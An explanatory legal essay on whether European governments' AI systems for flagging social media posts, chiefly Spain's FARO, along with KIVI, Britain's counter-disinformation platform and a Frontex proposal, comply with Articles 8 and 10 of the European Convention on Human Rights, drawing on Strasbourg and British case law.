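# Legality and foreseeability when governments use AI to monitor political speech

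## The European test for restricting speech, and how a classifier works

Several European governments use software to search public social media posts for content that may be unlawful, and officials then ask platforms to remove some of them. Spain's FARO is one such system. Because a state body does the searching and many of the posts concern politics, the practice raises questions under the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 8 protects private life. A state may restrict either right if it meets certain conditions, which are much the same for both.

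These systems rely on a classifier, a program that assigns a post to a category, usually by scoring it and comparing the score with a threshold. A state flagging system is the larger process in which a public body uses the classifier to help find posts and refers some of them to a platform, a regulator or a prosecutor.

### What Article 10 protects

Article 10 gives everyone the right to hold opinions, and to receive and pass on information and ideas, without interference by public authorities. The classic statement of its scope is in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for teenagers with a frank section on sex. Police seized hundreds of copies, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court), which decides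 complaints under the Convention, held that Article 10 covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb the State or any sector of the population", as well as ideas that people welcome or ignore. But Handyside lost by thirteen votes to one, because the majority thought the English courts were entitled to conclude that the book would harm the morals of many of the children who read it.

Handyside argued that the protection of morals was a pretext for silencing a small publisher whose politics some people disliked. The Strasbourg Court checked this against the facts and rejected it, partly because the authorities had let a revised edition circulate with its anti-authoritarian passages intact. So the Court will examine whether a stated purpose is the real one, at least where it has evidence of how officials treated comparable material. A system that flags political speech produces a great deal of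 such evidence, but it is useful only if outsiders can get access to the records.

### Four questions, in order

A court applying Article 10 first asks whether there was an interference, meaning an act of public authority that limits freedom of expression. If there was none, the state normally has nothing to justify. Interference covers much more than prosecution. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to its Article 10 case law (2025) lists many examples, including written warnings that a prosecutor's office sent to officials of an organisation behind some public demonstrations.

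If the state has interfered with freedom of expression, it must show three things. First, the interference must have been "prescribed by law". This is the requirement of legality, which means that the interference must have a basis in domestic law. People must be able to find that law and foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of their actions, and the law must protect them against arbitrary use. Second, the interference must have pursued an aim listed in the second paragraph of Article 10. Third, it must have been "necessary in a democratic society".

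The list of aims is closed. It covers national security, territorial integrity and public safety; preventing disorder or crime; protecting health, morals, and other people's reputation and rights; protecting confidential information; and maintaining the authority and impartiality of the courts. It does not include accuracy or civility, so a government that wants false or hateful posts taken down has to connect the removal to a listed aim, such as protecting the rights of the people the posts attack. Governments rarely have much trouble doing this. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) describes the Court's practice on aims as "quite succinct", although the judges have sometimes refused to accept the aim a government relied on.

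Necessity is harder to show. According to the European Court of Human Rights, it decides most Article 10 cases on this question. The interference must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. "Necessary" here means less than "indispensable" but more than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". The Court asks whether the national authorities gave relevant and sufficient reasons, and whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim.

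The order matters because if a measure lacks an adequate basis in law, the Court can find a violation without asking whether the aim was legitimate or the measure proportionate. A government could run a well-meant and fairly accurate monitoring programme and still lose because no law properly authorised it. In several cases, though, the Court has found legality and necessity so closely linked that it examined them together. One of these, *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), is about the closest case on the older technology to the monitoring of posts.

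### Why Article 8 applies as well

Russian police found photographs and a video of Nikolay Glukhin's solo demonstration on a Telegram channel. They used facial recognition to identify him, and then to locate and arrest him on the underground. The Strasbourg Court found that the use of facial recognition violated Article 8 and that his conviction for demonstrating violated Article 10.

Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and it can also cover a public post because of what the state does with the post afterwards. In its guide to data protection (2025), the European Court of Human Rights counts gathering and storing public information about a person, for example about political activity, as data processing, and adds that it "almost always" regards such measures as interferences. One exception is *Mehmedovic v Switzerland* (2018), where investigators had picked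 up sparse information about the applicant by coincidence, the information had no relevance to their inquiry, and the Court found no interference. An interference is more likely when the recording is systematic or permanent, or when the state collects information on a particular person. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, a handbook page on AI in law enforcement, places data that reveal political opinions in a special category that receives heightened protection.

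Article 8 requires interferences to be "in accordance with the law", while Article 10 requires them to be "prescribed by law". The equally authentic French text uses the same phrase in both articles, and the Court reads the two as one requirement. Lawyers can therefore use arguments about legality from Article 8 surveillance cases in Article 10 speech cases, with some adjustment where the surveillance was secret.

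The lists of aims differ slightly. Article 8 adds the economic well-being of the country and leaves out territorial integrity. A state that collected separatist posts to protect its territory would therefore have to justify the collection by another aim, presumably national security or the prevention of disorder.

### Which court decides, and how much it leaves to the state

A person who objects to what a flagging system did has to start in the national courts and can apply to the Strasbourg Court only after using the available domestic remedies. The Strasbourg Court accepts the national courts' interpretation of domestic law unless that interpretation is arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable. The Council of Europe says the Strasbourg Court has "the final say" on what the Convention means, and its judgments bind the state concerned.

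The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, belongs to a different organisation. It interprets EU law for the 27 member states, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. National judges can send it questions about EU law during a case. Every EU state is also a member of the Council of Europe, so a Spanish ministry may have to comply with both EU law and the Convention. Their rules on speech are mostly the same. Article 11 of the Charter repeats the core of Article 10 of the Convention. Media Defence's *Freedom of Expression and Online Restrictions* explains that Article 52(3) of the Charter gives the right the same meaning and scope, so limits under EU law may not go beyond those the Convention allows.

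The EU has not joined the Convention, so a complaint in Strasbourg must name a state, not an EU institution. The Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026 on whether a revised draft accession agreement is compatible with the EU Treaties. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, urges the judges to find that it is not.

The Strasbourg Court also gives national authorities some room, called the margin of appreciation, to judge whether a restriction is needed. This explains why Handyside lost. The judges found no common European conception of morals, and they thought national authorities were better placed to say what morals required because they were closer to their own societies. The Court still gives the final ruling, and the width of the margin varies with the subject. It is wide on national security and on moral questions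 that divide European states. It is narrow on press freedom, and the Court is similarly strict about restrictions on political debate. A system that searches political posts in the name of national security involves both a subject where the margin is wide and one where the Court is strict, and much will depend on how the judges characterise the case.

### How a classifier sorts posts

Suppose a public body is searching for posts that dehumanise migrants, and someone writes, "The minister calls migrants parasites. The only parasites I can see work in the ministry." This post repeats the minister's insult to turn it on the ministry, so it doesn't dehumanise migrants, and we can assume it is lawful.

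The oldest method is a keyword rule. An official writes an instruction such as "mark any post in which 'migrants' and 'parasites' appear within five words of each other". The invented post matches, so the program wrongly marks it. The same rule misses a vicious post that spells "parasites" with a 4. The advantage of a keyword rule is that anyone who has it can work out the result in advance.

To train a model, people first read several thousand posts and label each one as dehumanising or acceptable. A training program converts the posts into numbers and adjusts the model's internal weights over many passes until its scores roughly match the labels. The model can then score unlabelled posts, say from 0 to 1. The invented post might get 0.71, because most of the training examples that put those two words together were abusive. The system would mark it at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8, and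 someone has to choose the threshold because nothing in the post determines it.

A prompted large language model needs no labelled examples from the public body. An official writes an instruction in ordinary prose, including a definition of the category. The system sends the instruction and the post to a general-purpose model, which returns a label and, on request, a score or a reason. The reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the label. A current model would very probably return "no" for the invented post, since such models handle quotation and sarcasm far better than word lists do. But the label depends on the instruction. If the official widens the definition to dehumanising language about "any group", the same model may well return "yes", because the staff of a ministry are a group. With that one-minute edit, a tool for protecting migrants also collects insults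 to the government.

All three methods make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a lawful post that the classifier wrongly marks as prohibited, like the invented post under the keyword rule. A false negative is a prohibited post that it misses. Two measures describe the balance between these mistakes: precision, the share of marked posts that are actually prohibited, and recall, the share of prohibited posts that the classifier marks.

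A made-up example shows why both are needed. Suppose a system scans a million posts, of which 1,000 are prohibited. At a threshold of 0.6, it marks 900 of the prohibited posts and one per cent of the lawful ones, which comes to 9,990. Recall is 90 per cent. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 per cent, so roughly eleven in every twelve marked posts are lawful. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as 99 per cent accurate, because it sorts 99 per cent of all posts correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the false positives to 500 and the correct hits to 600. Precision would then rise to about 55 per cent, but the system would miss four in ten prohibited posts. Prohibited posts are rare in almost any large collection, so a trade-off like this is hard to avoid.

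The figures also depend on who decided which posts were prohibited. In testing, this is usually decided by the people who labelled the posts, who are not judges. If their category is wider than the legal offence, a classifier can reproduce their labels perfectly and still flag lawful speech as prohibited.

The results also change over time. People change how they write, often to get round a filter, so operators retrain their models on newer examples or move to a newer language model. The invented post might score 0.71 in March and 0.44 in June, with no change to the post or to the law. Retraining can also repeat old mistakes. If the new examples are mainly posts that the old model marked and an officer confirmed, the posts it missed are left out, and retraining builds the officer's habit of confirming attacks on the ministry into the next model.

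### Where the legal questions arise

Suppose a ministry's system picks up the invented post. The system first copies the post, the account name and the date. Article 8 already applies at this stage, so the ministry needs a law that allows the collection. The system then classifies the post by computing a score. Even when done internally, this is processing under Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which defines processing to include "logical and/or arithmetical operations" on personal data. Classification also raises the question of whether the author could have foreseen the label. The system then stores the result. A record that an identifiable person wrote something "dehumanising" can outlast the post, and it matters how long the ministry keeps the record and who may consult it.

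At the referral stage, an officer picks some of the marked posts, possibly from thousands, and sends them to a platform, a regulator or a prosecutor. It is hard to argue that Article 10 does not apply at this stage, because a public authority is asking someone to act against particular words. If a post is removed, it is usually the platform that removes it, and as a private company it may cite only its own rules. The post's author may never learn that a ministry asked for the removal, and so may never think of taking the ministry to court.

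## Four systems that search public posts for the state

FARO does most of what the invented ministry above did. It copies public posts, labels them and counts them, and officials then ask platforms to take down a small number. OBERAXE, the Spanish Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia, runs the system. OBERAXE belongs to the Ministry of Inclusion, Social Security and Migration, so the ministry that runs Spain's migration policy also labels what people write about migration. OBERAXE's thirteen-page *Nota metodológica del Sistema FARO* (11 March 2025) is the fullest public account of the method.

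OBERAXE began monitoring social media in 2020, when the pandemic set off a wave of abuse against Asian people. It borrowed its method from the European Commission, which had been testing how platforms respond to notices about illegal hate speech. It then expanded its monitoring to racist, xenophobic, Islamophobic, antisemitic and anti-Roma posts. In October 2024 LaLiga, the Spanish football league, agreed to give the ministry an AI tool that tracked football-related hatred. A contractor, Séntisis Intelligence, adapted the tool for FARO, which started in March 2025.

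OBERAXE says the monitoring is meant to build up a picture of racism in Spain that can inform public policy, and to ask platforms to remove posts and see how they respond.

### From a search to a label

The software retrieves posts through the official interfaces that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X provide for outside programs, using searches written for each platform. A search can be a single keyword, several terms joined by AND, OR and NOT, or something more complicated. It can also cover particular channels and profiles, which the note does not list, and staff add new ones as they find them. The software can therefore regularly monitor an account because of who runs it or what it posted last month.

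FARO works mainly on text, though OBERAXE wants to extend it to images, video and audio. It collects only public material. OBERAXE's *Boletín extraordinario de monitorización del discurso de odio en redes sociales* (2025), a special issue on anti-migrant violence in the town of Torre Pacheco, confirms that the monitoring covers open profiles and excludes services such as Telegram.

Séntisis filters the results with its own technology for analysing Spanish, which combines AI techniques with more than 100,000 semantic rules. These rules are presumably more elaborate versions of the keyword rule in the previous section. OBERAXE sets the criteria that the rules implement, but the note includes none of the rules and no error rates.

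Every post that passes the filter counts as a "detected message", and headlines report the total. That total combines two layers, the narrower of which is hate speech in OBERAXE's strict sense. This layer covers posts that may amount to a crime or an administrative offence, or that break a platform's rules. The post must refer directly to people in a target group, such as migrants or Muslims, and attack them because of their origin, religion or a similar characteristic. Even this layer can include lawful posts, because a breach of platform rules is enough.

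The wider layer consists of "hateful speech and discriminatory narratives". OBERAXE calls these posts discriminatory and intolerant but does not consider them illegal, and accepts that they "may be covered by the umbrella of freedom of expression". Some posts fall into this layer because the target group is unclear or the motive ambiguous, others because the incitement is too mild to be unlawful. It also includes praise of Nazism, disinformation that stigmatises migrants, and some attacks on religions and places of worship.

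It also includes posts that promote or support "anti-immigration policies or actions that violate human rights". Without the last four words, the category would cover support for almost any restriction on immigration. But the note doesn't list which policies violate human rights, so somebody has to decide whether, for example, a post in favour of sending boats straight back to Morocco counts.

The software then sorts the captured posts using more than 100 categories. The published labels cover the target group, the type of attack, the tone, the gender of the people attacked and the event that prompted the post. The event label has sixteen possible values, including "elections", "public policies or action of a government", terrorism, squatting, sport, sexual assault and the arrival of boats. According to OBERAXE, a post about an election counts as detected only if it meets the criteria of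 one of the two layers.

If FARO's searches picked up the invented post about the minister and the parasites, the software should record no detection. If it wrongly recorded one, the entry might read "immigrants, dehumanises, government action, irony or sarcasm".

### What the staff do

Each month OBERAXE's staff review a sample of posts from the narrower layer. One person analyses each post and a supervisor checks the result. For 2025 they planned a sample of 3,500, or about 290 a month. The note does not explain how they choose the posts, so it is hard to tell how well the sample represents the rest.

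The review also helps to train the software. The sample contains only posts that FARO has already classed as hate speech, so the retraining problem from the previous section applies here. The staff partly make up for this by reading social media every day for new slang and coded phrases, and by adding search terms or changing the rules.

If a post in the sample meets the conditions for a notice, a staff member reports it to the platform as an ordinary user would. OBERAXE then records whether the post is gone after 24 hours, 48 hours or a week. During that week, the platform presumably doesn't know that the complaint came from a ministry. The delay makes sense as a test of how platforms treat ordinary people, but it makes much less sense if the post is dangerous.

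If the post is still up after a week, the staff report it again through a priority channel. OBERAXE calls this the "trusted flagger" route, but the note describes the platforms' own arrangements, such as YouTube's "Priority Flagger" and TikTok's "Approved Partner", rather than the formal trusted flagger status under the Digital Services Act, which has its own conditions. The platform can still refuse, and OBERAXE then records the post as not removed. Since 2023, OBERAXE has also sent possible hate crimes to the specialist prosecutor in the Attorney General's office.

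### Detected posts and reported posts

According to OBERAXE's *Boletín de monitorización del discurso de odio en redes sociales* (2025), the FARO software detected 531,727 posts from 1 January to 25 July 2025, and OBERAXE's staff reported 1,809 of them, about one in 294. Platforms removed 595. According to a footnote, notices are not automated and need human assessment.

The government has published two totals for posts detected in 2025. Ministerio de Inclusión's *La monitorización del OBERAXE logra con las plataformas un nuevo hito* (2026), a January press release, gives 808,176. La Moncloa's *The Government announces new measures to combat hate in the digital environment* (2026), a March release from the prime minister's office, gives "more than 845,000". The planned sample of 3,500 is less than half of one per cent of either total.

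Official documents often confuse detected posts with reported ones. The July 2025 bulletin calls all 531,727 detected posts "reportable", although under OBERAXE's own method the wider layer of detected posts is not. The ministry's January release gives 28,978 as the number of messages OBERAXE reported to platforms in December, and later as the number detected. The Torre Pacheco bulletin counts 138,204 reportable posts over 17 days in July 2025 and states that 22 per cent of them were removed. That would be about 30,000 removals, but platforms had removed only 595 posts at OBERAXE's request since the start of the year, so the 22 per cent must refer to the posts that OBERAXE reported.

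In 2025 the Spanish state got roughly a hundred posts removed a month, although a reader who took these documents at face value would think the number reached tens of thousands in a bad month. The same arithmetic means that software alone labelled nearly all of the detected posts, and staff at OBERAXE may never have read them.

In OBERAXE's assessment, 96 per cent of its notices in 2024 concerned posts that broke the platform's rules. Some of those posts may also have been illegal, but the bulletin gives no separate figure for them.

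### The 2026 bulletins

The July issue of OBERAXE's *Boletín mensual de monitorización del discurso de odio en redes sociales* (2026) reports 57,406 detected posts. Platforms removed 70 per cent of the sample that OBERAXE reported to them, up from 61 per cent in June. They removed only 12 per cent of the sample after an ordinary notice. The other 58 per cent, about two thirds of the posts still up after the first week, came down after a notice through the priority channel, where platforms could see who was asking.

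Removal rates have risen a great deal since 2025, though not on every platform:

| Share of reported posts removed | 1 January to 25 July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| X | 9% | 67% | 93% |
| Facebook | 36% | 42% | 74% |
| Instagram | 32% | 38% | 71% |
| YouTube | 5% | 32% | 14% |
| All five | 33% | 62% | 70% |

The change at X is the most striking, and the priority channel accounted for 99 per cent of X's removals in July 2026. The ministry credits a working group in which its officials meet the platforms. The ministry may well be right, but the sample changes every month and the monthly numbers for each platform are small. The rates also slightly overstate the platforms' own removals, because OBERAXE counts a post as removed within 24 hours even if its author deleted it.

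The ministry goes further and treats December's low count of detected posts as proof that the working group is effective. This is hard to believe, because removing a few hundred posts could not have caused detections to fall by 10,076 between November and December. By September 2026, the monthly count was more than three times December's.

The latest bulletin covers October 2026. *Menos mensajes de odio no es menos racismo* (Afroféminas, 2026), an article in a Spanish anti-racist magazine, reports that FARO detected 64,625 posts, down from 96,270 in September. *Los mensajes de odio en redes bajan un 33 % en octubre* (Zahinos González, 2026) gives the same total, but the share aimed at migrants in general is 30 per cent in the first account and 22 per cent in the second.

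OBERAXE published this bulletin on 17 November, twelve days before a general election. Public policy prompted 37 per cent of the posts, compared with 17 per cent in July, and the election announcement prompted another 8 per cent. Europa Press' *La acampada por la vivienda y el anuncio electoral impulsan nuevos mensajes* (2026) has both the election announcement and a protest camp over housing in its headline. In July the public policy posts were largely about the government's regularisation of undocumented migrants and the EU's migration pact. Some questioned public spending on migration and presented migrants as undeserving of it.

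It is unclear whether these percentages are shares of the posts analysed or of all posts detected. Afroféminas takes them as shares of the analysed sample, while the July bulletin switches between "detected" and "analysed" posts. Eight per cent would be about 23 posts if the base is the analysed sample and that is still about 290 a month, but more than 5,000 if the base is everything FARO detected.

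In both bulletins, OBERAXE advises caution with the data because it is still optimising the AI tool. About a third of each month's posts used irony or sarcasm, which are harder for automated systems to classify. As Afroféminas points out, a fall in the total can reflect a change in what the software recognises as well as in what people write.

### HODIO, a ranking of platforms

On 11 March 2026 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a second Spanish tool, HODIO, short for "Footprint of Hate and Polarisation", which he compared to a carbon footprint. It will combine quantitative analysis with expert review to measure how much hateful content each social network carries, and the government will publish the results every six months. The government hopes that users will take the results into account when choosing networks and that platforms will reduce hateful content to avoid a bad score.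 La Moncloa did not mention notices or removals in its announcement.

Counting from the announcement, the first results were due in September 2026. None seem to have appeared by early December.

OBERAXE acknowledges in its note on FARO that the share of posts detected on each network depends partly on what searches the network's interface allows. If HODIO relies on similar data, a ranking of this kind could make a network that gives researchers generous access look worse than one that shares very little.

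Prime Minister Sánchez accepted that hatred does not belong to one ideology, but called its use in today's Spain "totally asymmetrical", because for some it is "their main electoral asset" (La Moncloa, 2026). He was describing political rivals while launching a state tool to measure hatred, which bears on whether such tools can favour the party in office.

### Germany's KIVI

Germany's media authorities, the public bodies that supervise private broadcasting and much online media, operate KIVI. German law gives them some independence from the governments of the federal states. The 16 states have 14 authorities, because Berlin shares one with Brandenburg and Hamburg shares one with Schleswig-Holstein. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia developed KIVI with a Berlin software company, Condat, and began using it in 2021. The others have since adopted it.

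The software searches more than 10,000 pages a day on websites and social networks. It looks for material such as incitement to hatred, Holocaust denial, the symbols of banned organisations, and pornography that children can access. When it finds a suspected breach, a member of staff examines the page before the authority acts. The authority can then open proceedings against whoever is responsible for the page, ask the platform to remove it, or pass the case to prosecutors.

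KIVI searches for breaches of the law, so a lawful political post among its results is a mistake that the reviewer is supposed to discard. FARO, by contrast, collects some lawful posts on purpose. Human review is also more credible at KIVI's scale. If the software wrongly flagged one per cent of 10,000 pages a day, the staff of 14 authorities would together have to discard about a hundred lawful pages.

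### Britain's data platform and the unit behind it

The British government set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019. The unit moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023 and later that year became the National Security Online Information Team. Its staff look for misleading online material that they think threatens public safety or national security, and can refer posts to platforms. The government says that platforms decide what to do under their own terms of service, and that the unit does not refer posts by journalists or members of parliament.

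Faculty, a London AI company, developed the Counter Disinformation Data Platform under a contract worth about £2.3 million. Documents that the department disclosed to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, became public in early 2025. They describe a tool focused on national security that officials could redirect to any other priority. In that respect it resembles the prompted language model in the previous section.

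In August 2024, during the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, the unit's officials emailed at least one social media platform about posts that worried them. A committee of the US House of Representatives published some of the emails in 2025. The officials' concerns included claims that the police treated some groups more leniently than others, which, accurate or not, is a criticism of the state. The emails do not show that the data platform found those posts.

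The unit was still operating in 2025. The government does not regularly publish the number of posts the unit refers, so there is no British equivalent of OBERAXE's removal rate.

### The proposal for Frontex

The European Commission's October 2026 proposal for Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, is relevant to the same kind of searching. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text.

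In 2019 Frontex invited companies to bid for a contract, worth up to €400,000, to analyse social media for trends in irregular migration. The monitoring would have covered migrants and smugglers, as well as diaspora communities and civil society groups inside the EU. Frontex withdrew the tender after Privacy International, a campaign group, asked what legal basis it had.

A border agency has less reason than OBERAXE to ask for a post to be removed. It is more likely to want the information in the post, to predict movements of people or investigate smuggling. The person who wrote it could then be affected even if the post stays up.

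| System | Operator | Target | Human role | What happens to a flagged post | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARO (Spain) | OBERAXE, in the migration ministry | Racist and similar hate speech, plus lawful "discriminatory narratives" | Staff review a monthly sample and send every notice | Most are only labelled and counted; a few go to a platform, and possible crimes to a prosecutor | Method, live figures, regular bulletins |
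| KIVI (Germany) | 14 media authorities | Suspected breaches of media and criminal law | Staff review each case before any action | Dismissal, regulatory proceedings, a removal request or referral to prosecutors | General descriptions of the tool and its use |
| Counter Disinformation Data Platform (Britain) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Disinformation, with a national security focus that officials can change | Officials decide what to refer | The unit can refer it to a platform, which applies its own terms | General descriptions; much of the detail comes from disclosed documents |
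| Frontex proposal (EU) | Frontex | Depends on the final text; the 2019 tender concerned irregular migration | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

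## Whether watching, labelling or flagging a post is an interference

If nothing in FARO amounts to an interference, OBERAXE does not have to justify it under the Convention. But reading a post, storing it with a label, counting it in a published total and asking a platform to remove it affect the author in different ways.

### Reading public posts

An official who scrolls through X and keeps no record almost certainly does not interfere with anyone's rights. Likewise, the Strasbourg Court considers that watching a public place through a camera that does not record is not in itself an interference with private life, though this can change once a "systematic or permanent record" exists.

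Software complicates the question of interference because it has to copy a post, at least briefly, to score it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers that processing biometric data is a serious interference even if the police delete the facial template as soon as it fails to match. A lawyer could try to extend this reasoning to posts, since political opinions and biometric data both receive special protection. The argument looks weak for a post that the software discards within a second, because nobody learns anything from that post, whereas a facial template can identify a stranger.

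People who cannot prove that the state watched them can sometimes establish an interference from the existence of the surveillance law alone. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the Strasbourg Court accepted this for a Swedish law on intercepting communications, which could affect anyone who used a mobile phone or the internet without their being notified. An applicant would find this argument harder to make against FARO, because it covers public posts and the government advertises it.

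### Keeping records of political activity

Most of the case law concerns storage. According to the Council of Europe, the Swedish secret services watched five people because of their political activities. They were Ingrid Segerstedt-Wiberg, a prominent human rights activist; Per Nygren, a journalist who had written about Nazism and the secret service; and three people who had been active on the left in the 1960s and 1970s. All five complained that the security service still held material about them.

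In *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden* (2006), the Strasbourg Court held that the applicants' records concerned private life, including "those parts of the information that were public", because the authorities had systematically collected and stored them. Sweden could justify keeping the record on Segerstedt-Wiberg herself, which concerned a 1990 bomb threat against her, but not the records on the other four applicants, some of which were more than thirty years old. The Court found violations of those four applicants' rights under Articles 8, 10 and 11, the last of which protects assembly and association. They had produced no specific evidence that the files had hindered their political activity, but the Court held that unjustified storage of data about political opinions was enough by itself to breach Articles 10 and 11.

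A more recent file concerned John Catt, who had campaigned for peace since 1948 and in 2005 began attending demonstrations against a British weapons manufacturer. The group that organised them was violent, but Catt had no convictions. Police officers mentioned him in reports mainly about other people. Most entries recorded only his presence, date of birth and address, though some described his appearance. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Extremism Database is in Breach of the European Convention* counts 66 entries between March 2005 and October 2009. In 2010 Catt asked the Association of Chief Police Officers to delete them, and it refused.

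The UK Supreme Court accepted that the database interfered with Catt's private life but found the interference justified. *Privacy and the peace protestor* (Ruck Keene, 2019) explains that the Strasbourg Court reached the opposite result in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), holding that keeping the records violated Article 8. White (2019) points out that the judges considered the collection justified but objected to the retention, particularly because there were so few safeguards. The British government had conceded that there was an interference, so nobody argued whether there was one, which is the most important question here.

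### From a Telegram channel to an arrest

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing criminal charges over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the five years in prison that Kotov might receive. By the next day, the underground police's anti-extremism unit had found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, through what its report called "monitoring of the internet". Officers printed and kept screenshots.

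Nothing in the images identified Glukhin, but in less than two days the police had his name and home address. They also collected recordings from cameras in the underground. On 30 August they arrested him at a station and, according to Glukhin, told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him.

Russian law allowed solo demonstrations without notice unless the demonstrator used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283.

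In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Strasbourg Court accepted that the police had used facial recognition, although their reports did not mention it and Russian law did not require them to record its use. Nobody had offered another explanation for how the police had identified the applicant so quickly, and the Russian government had not explicitly denied using the technology. The government had also relied on a decree about cameras in the underground, which looked like an implicit admission. This reasoning could help someone who suspects that a ministry asked a platform to remove a post but has no access to the request.

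The Court found a violation of Article 8 because facial recognition was particularly intrusive, the data revealed Glukhin's political opinion, and his offence was minor and peaceful. It also found that his arrest and conviction violated Article 10. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for costs. Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022 but remained responsible for earlier events.

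For FARO, the important step came before facial recognition, when officers searched the internet and saved what they found. The European Court of Human Rights had asked the parties in *Glukhin* specifically about "the Internet monitoring by the police", but its judgment treated the screenshots, camera recordings and facial recognition together as one interference. *Glukhin* therefore does not settle whether finding and saving the post would have been enough. Citing *Catt* and other cases, the Court repeated that collecting and storing data on particular individuals is an interference even if the data concern only their public activities. But Russia, like Britain in *Catt*, had not contested the interference.

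### Salman Butt and the Home Office

In Salman Butt's case, the British government disputed that there was an interference. Butt edits Islam21C, a website about Islamic beliefs, and used to speak at universities. The Home Office's Extremism Analysis Unit received weekly digests about campus events from Student Rights, an organisation set up by a British think tank. Two of the events featured Butt. In September 2015 a government press release on extremism in universities named him as one of six speakers who had expressed views "contrary to British values". After Butt's member of parliament asked for the evidence, the unit searched its databases, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Islam21C. A minister then described some of the results to Parliament.

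In *R (Butt) -v- SSHD* (2019), the Court of Appeal rejected Butt's privacy claim for two reasons. The judges held that he could not reasonably expect privacy for views that he had published and wanted others to adopt, and that the Home Office unit had gathered too little, on only three occasions, to amount to a systematic record of him. They also noticed a tension in his complaining both that the state recorded his views and that it made them harder to spread.

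This tension is smaller than it looks, because a person can want an audience without wanting the government to keep a file on them. The Court of Appeal also treated a reasonable expectation of privacy as something an applicant must always show, but four years later, in *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg Court called it "a significant, although not necessarily conclusive, factor". The Court of Appeal's second reason is stronger, because the Strasbourg Court usually looks for systematic or permanent records when the information is public.

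Butt applied to the Strasbourg Court in July 2020, and that October, in *Butt v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the Court asked the parties whether there had been an interference. The government had argued in the British courts that Butt had no right to privacy in his statements because they were public. As Privacy International's *Salman Butt v the United Kingdom* summarises, the group intervened to argue that people do not expect the authorities to process their social media posts for security purposes, even when the posts are public.

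Meanwhile, Butt was suing for libel and breaches of data protection law, and it emerged that officials had named him by mistake. According to the High Court's judgment in *Butt v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Extremism Analysis Unit had opposed naming anyone in the press release. Press Gazette's *Govt pays compensation to website editor falsely labelled 'extremist hate preacher'* (2021) reports that the government apologised and paid him compensation that November. The New Arab's *Priti Patel apologises for UK report falsely calling Muslim man 'hate preacher'* quotes the government's lawyer as accepting that the allegation was "wholly false". After the apology, Butt's solicitors, Bindmans, described the Strasbourg case as still pending. The Strasbourg court does not seem to have published a ruling since.

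### What the label adds

Suppose FARO wrongly stores the invented post about the minister and the parasites. If the entry holds a single post and its author's account name, it resembles Butt's thin file, and a British court would probably find no interference. If it is one of twenty entries about the same person, because staff have set the software to follow that profile, the record looks much more like Catt's. Deleting the account name may not help much if the full text remains, since anyone can paste the text into a search engine and may find the author. If officials can search the database by account name, they can compile scattered entries into a file within seconds.

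The label strengthens the author's case because the author published only the post, not an official finding that it "dehumanises" anyone. However, the High Court rejected a similar argument from Butt. According to FLAC, an Irish legal rights organisation, the judge held that assessing Butt's activities as extremist was not an interference, whether or not the assessment was right.

An older case, *Hewitt and Harman v United Kingdom*, gives the argument some support. The British security services had classified two officers of a civil liberties group as "communist sympathisers" and "subversives". The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Strasbourg Court, found a violation of their right to private life. The Court of Appeal thought the case irrelevant to Butt because the surveillance in *Hewitt* was secret and drew partly on intercepted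 calls and letters. That distinction is fair and would also help OBERAXE. But a lasting, searchable collection of named people's political posts, each with an official label, is close enough to the Swedish files that the Strasbourg Court would probably call it an interference.

### Publishing totals

A monthly total of detected posts doesn't identify anyone or stop anyone from posting. The Strasbourg Court hears complaints from people directly affected by a measure, so someone whose post was one of tens of thousands detected would struggle to show that the total itself had affected them.

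Publishing names is different, as Butt's experience suggests. The right-wing weekly *Junge Freiheit* brought a case to the German Federal Constitutional Court after North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence service included it in annual reports on extremism. No official had banned or censored the newspaper, but the court held in 2005 that the reports restricted press freedom because they could put off readers, advertisers and contributors. On that reasoning, a Spanish bulletin that named particular channels as sources of hate speech could interfere with their expression even if every post stayed up.

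HODIO's ranking will name platforms. Companies also have rights under Article 10, so a platform could argue that a government ranking intended to influence users' choices puts pressure on the platform over what it publishes. The government would answer that it is entitled to publish accurate information about large companies, which seems a good answer as long as the ranking is accurate.

### Asking a platform to remove a post

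A government can argue that flagging is not an interference either. The post is public, so an official may read it. Any user may report a post, so the official exercises no special power by reporting one. The platform then decides under its own rules whether to remove the post. If it does, then on this argument no public authority has limited anyone's expression.

The fact that the post is public does not help the government much under Article 10, which protects public speech above all. It is useful mainly as a defence to a privacy claim about reading the post.

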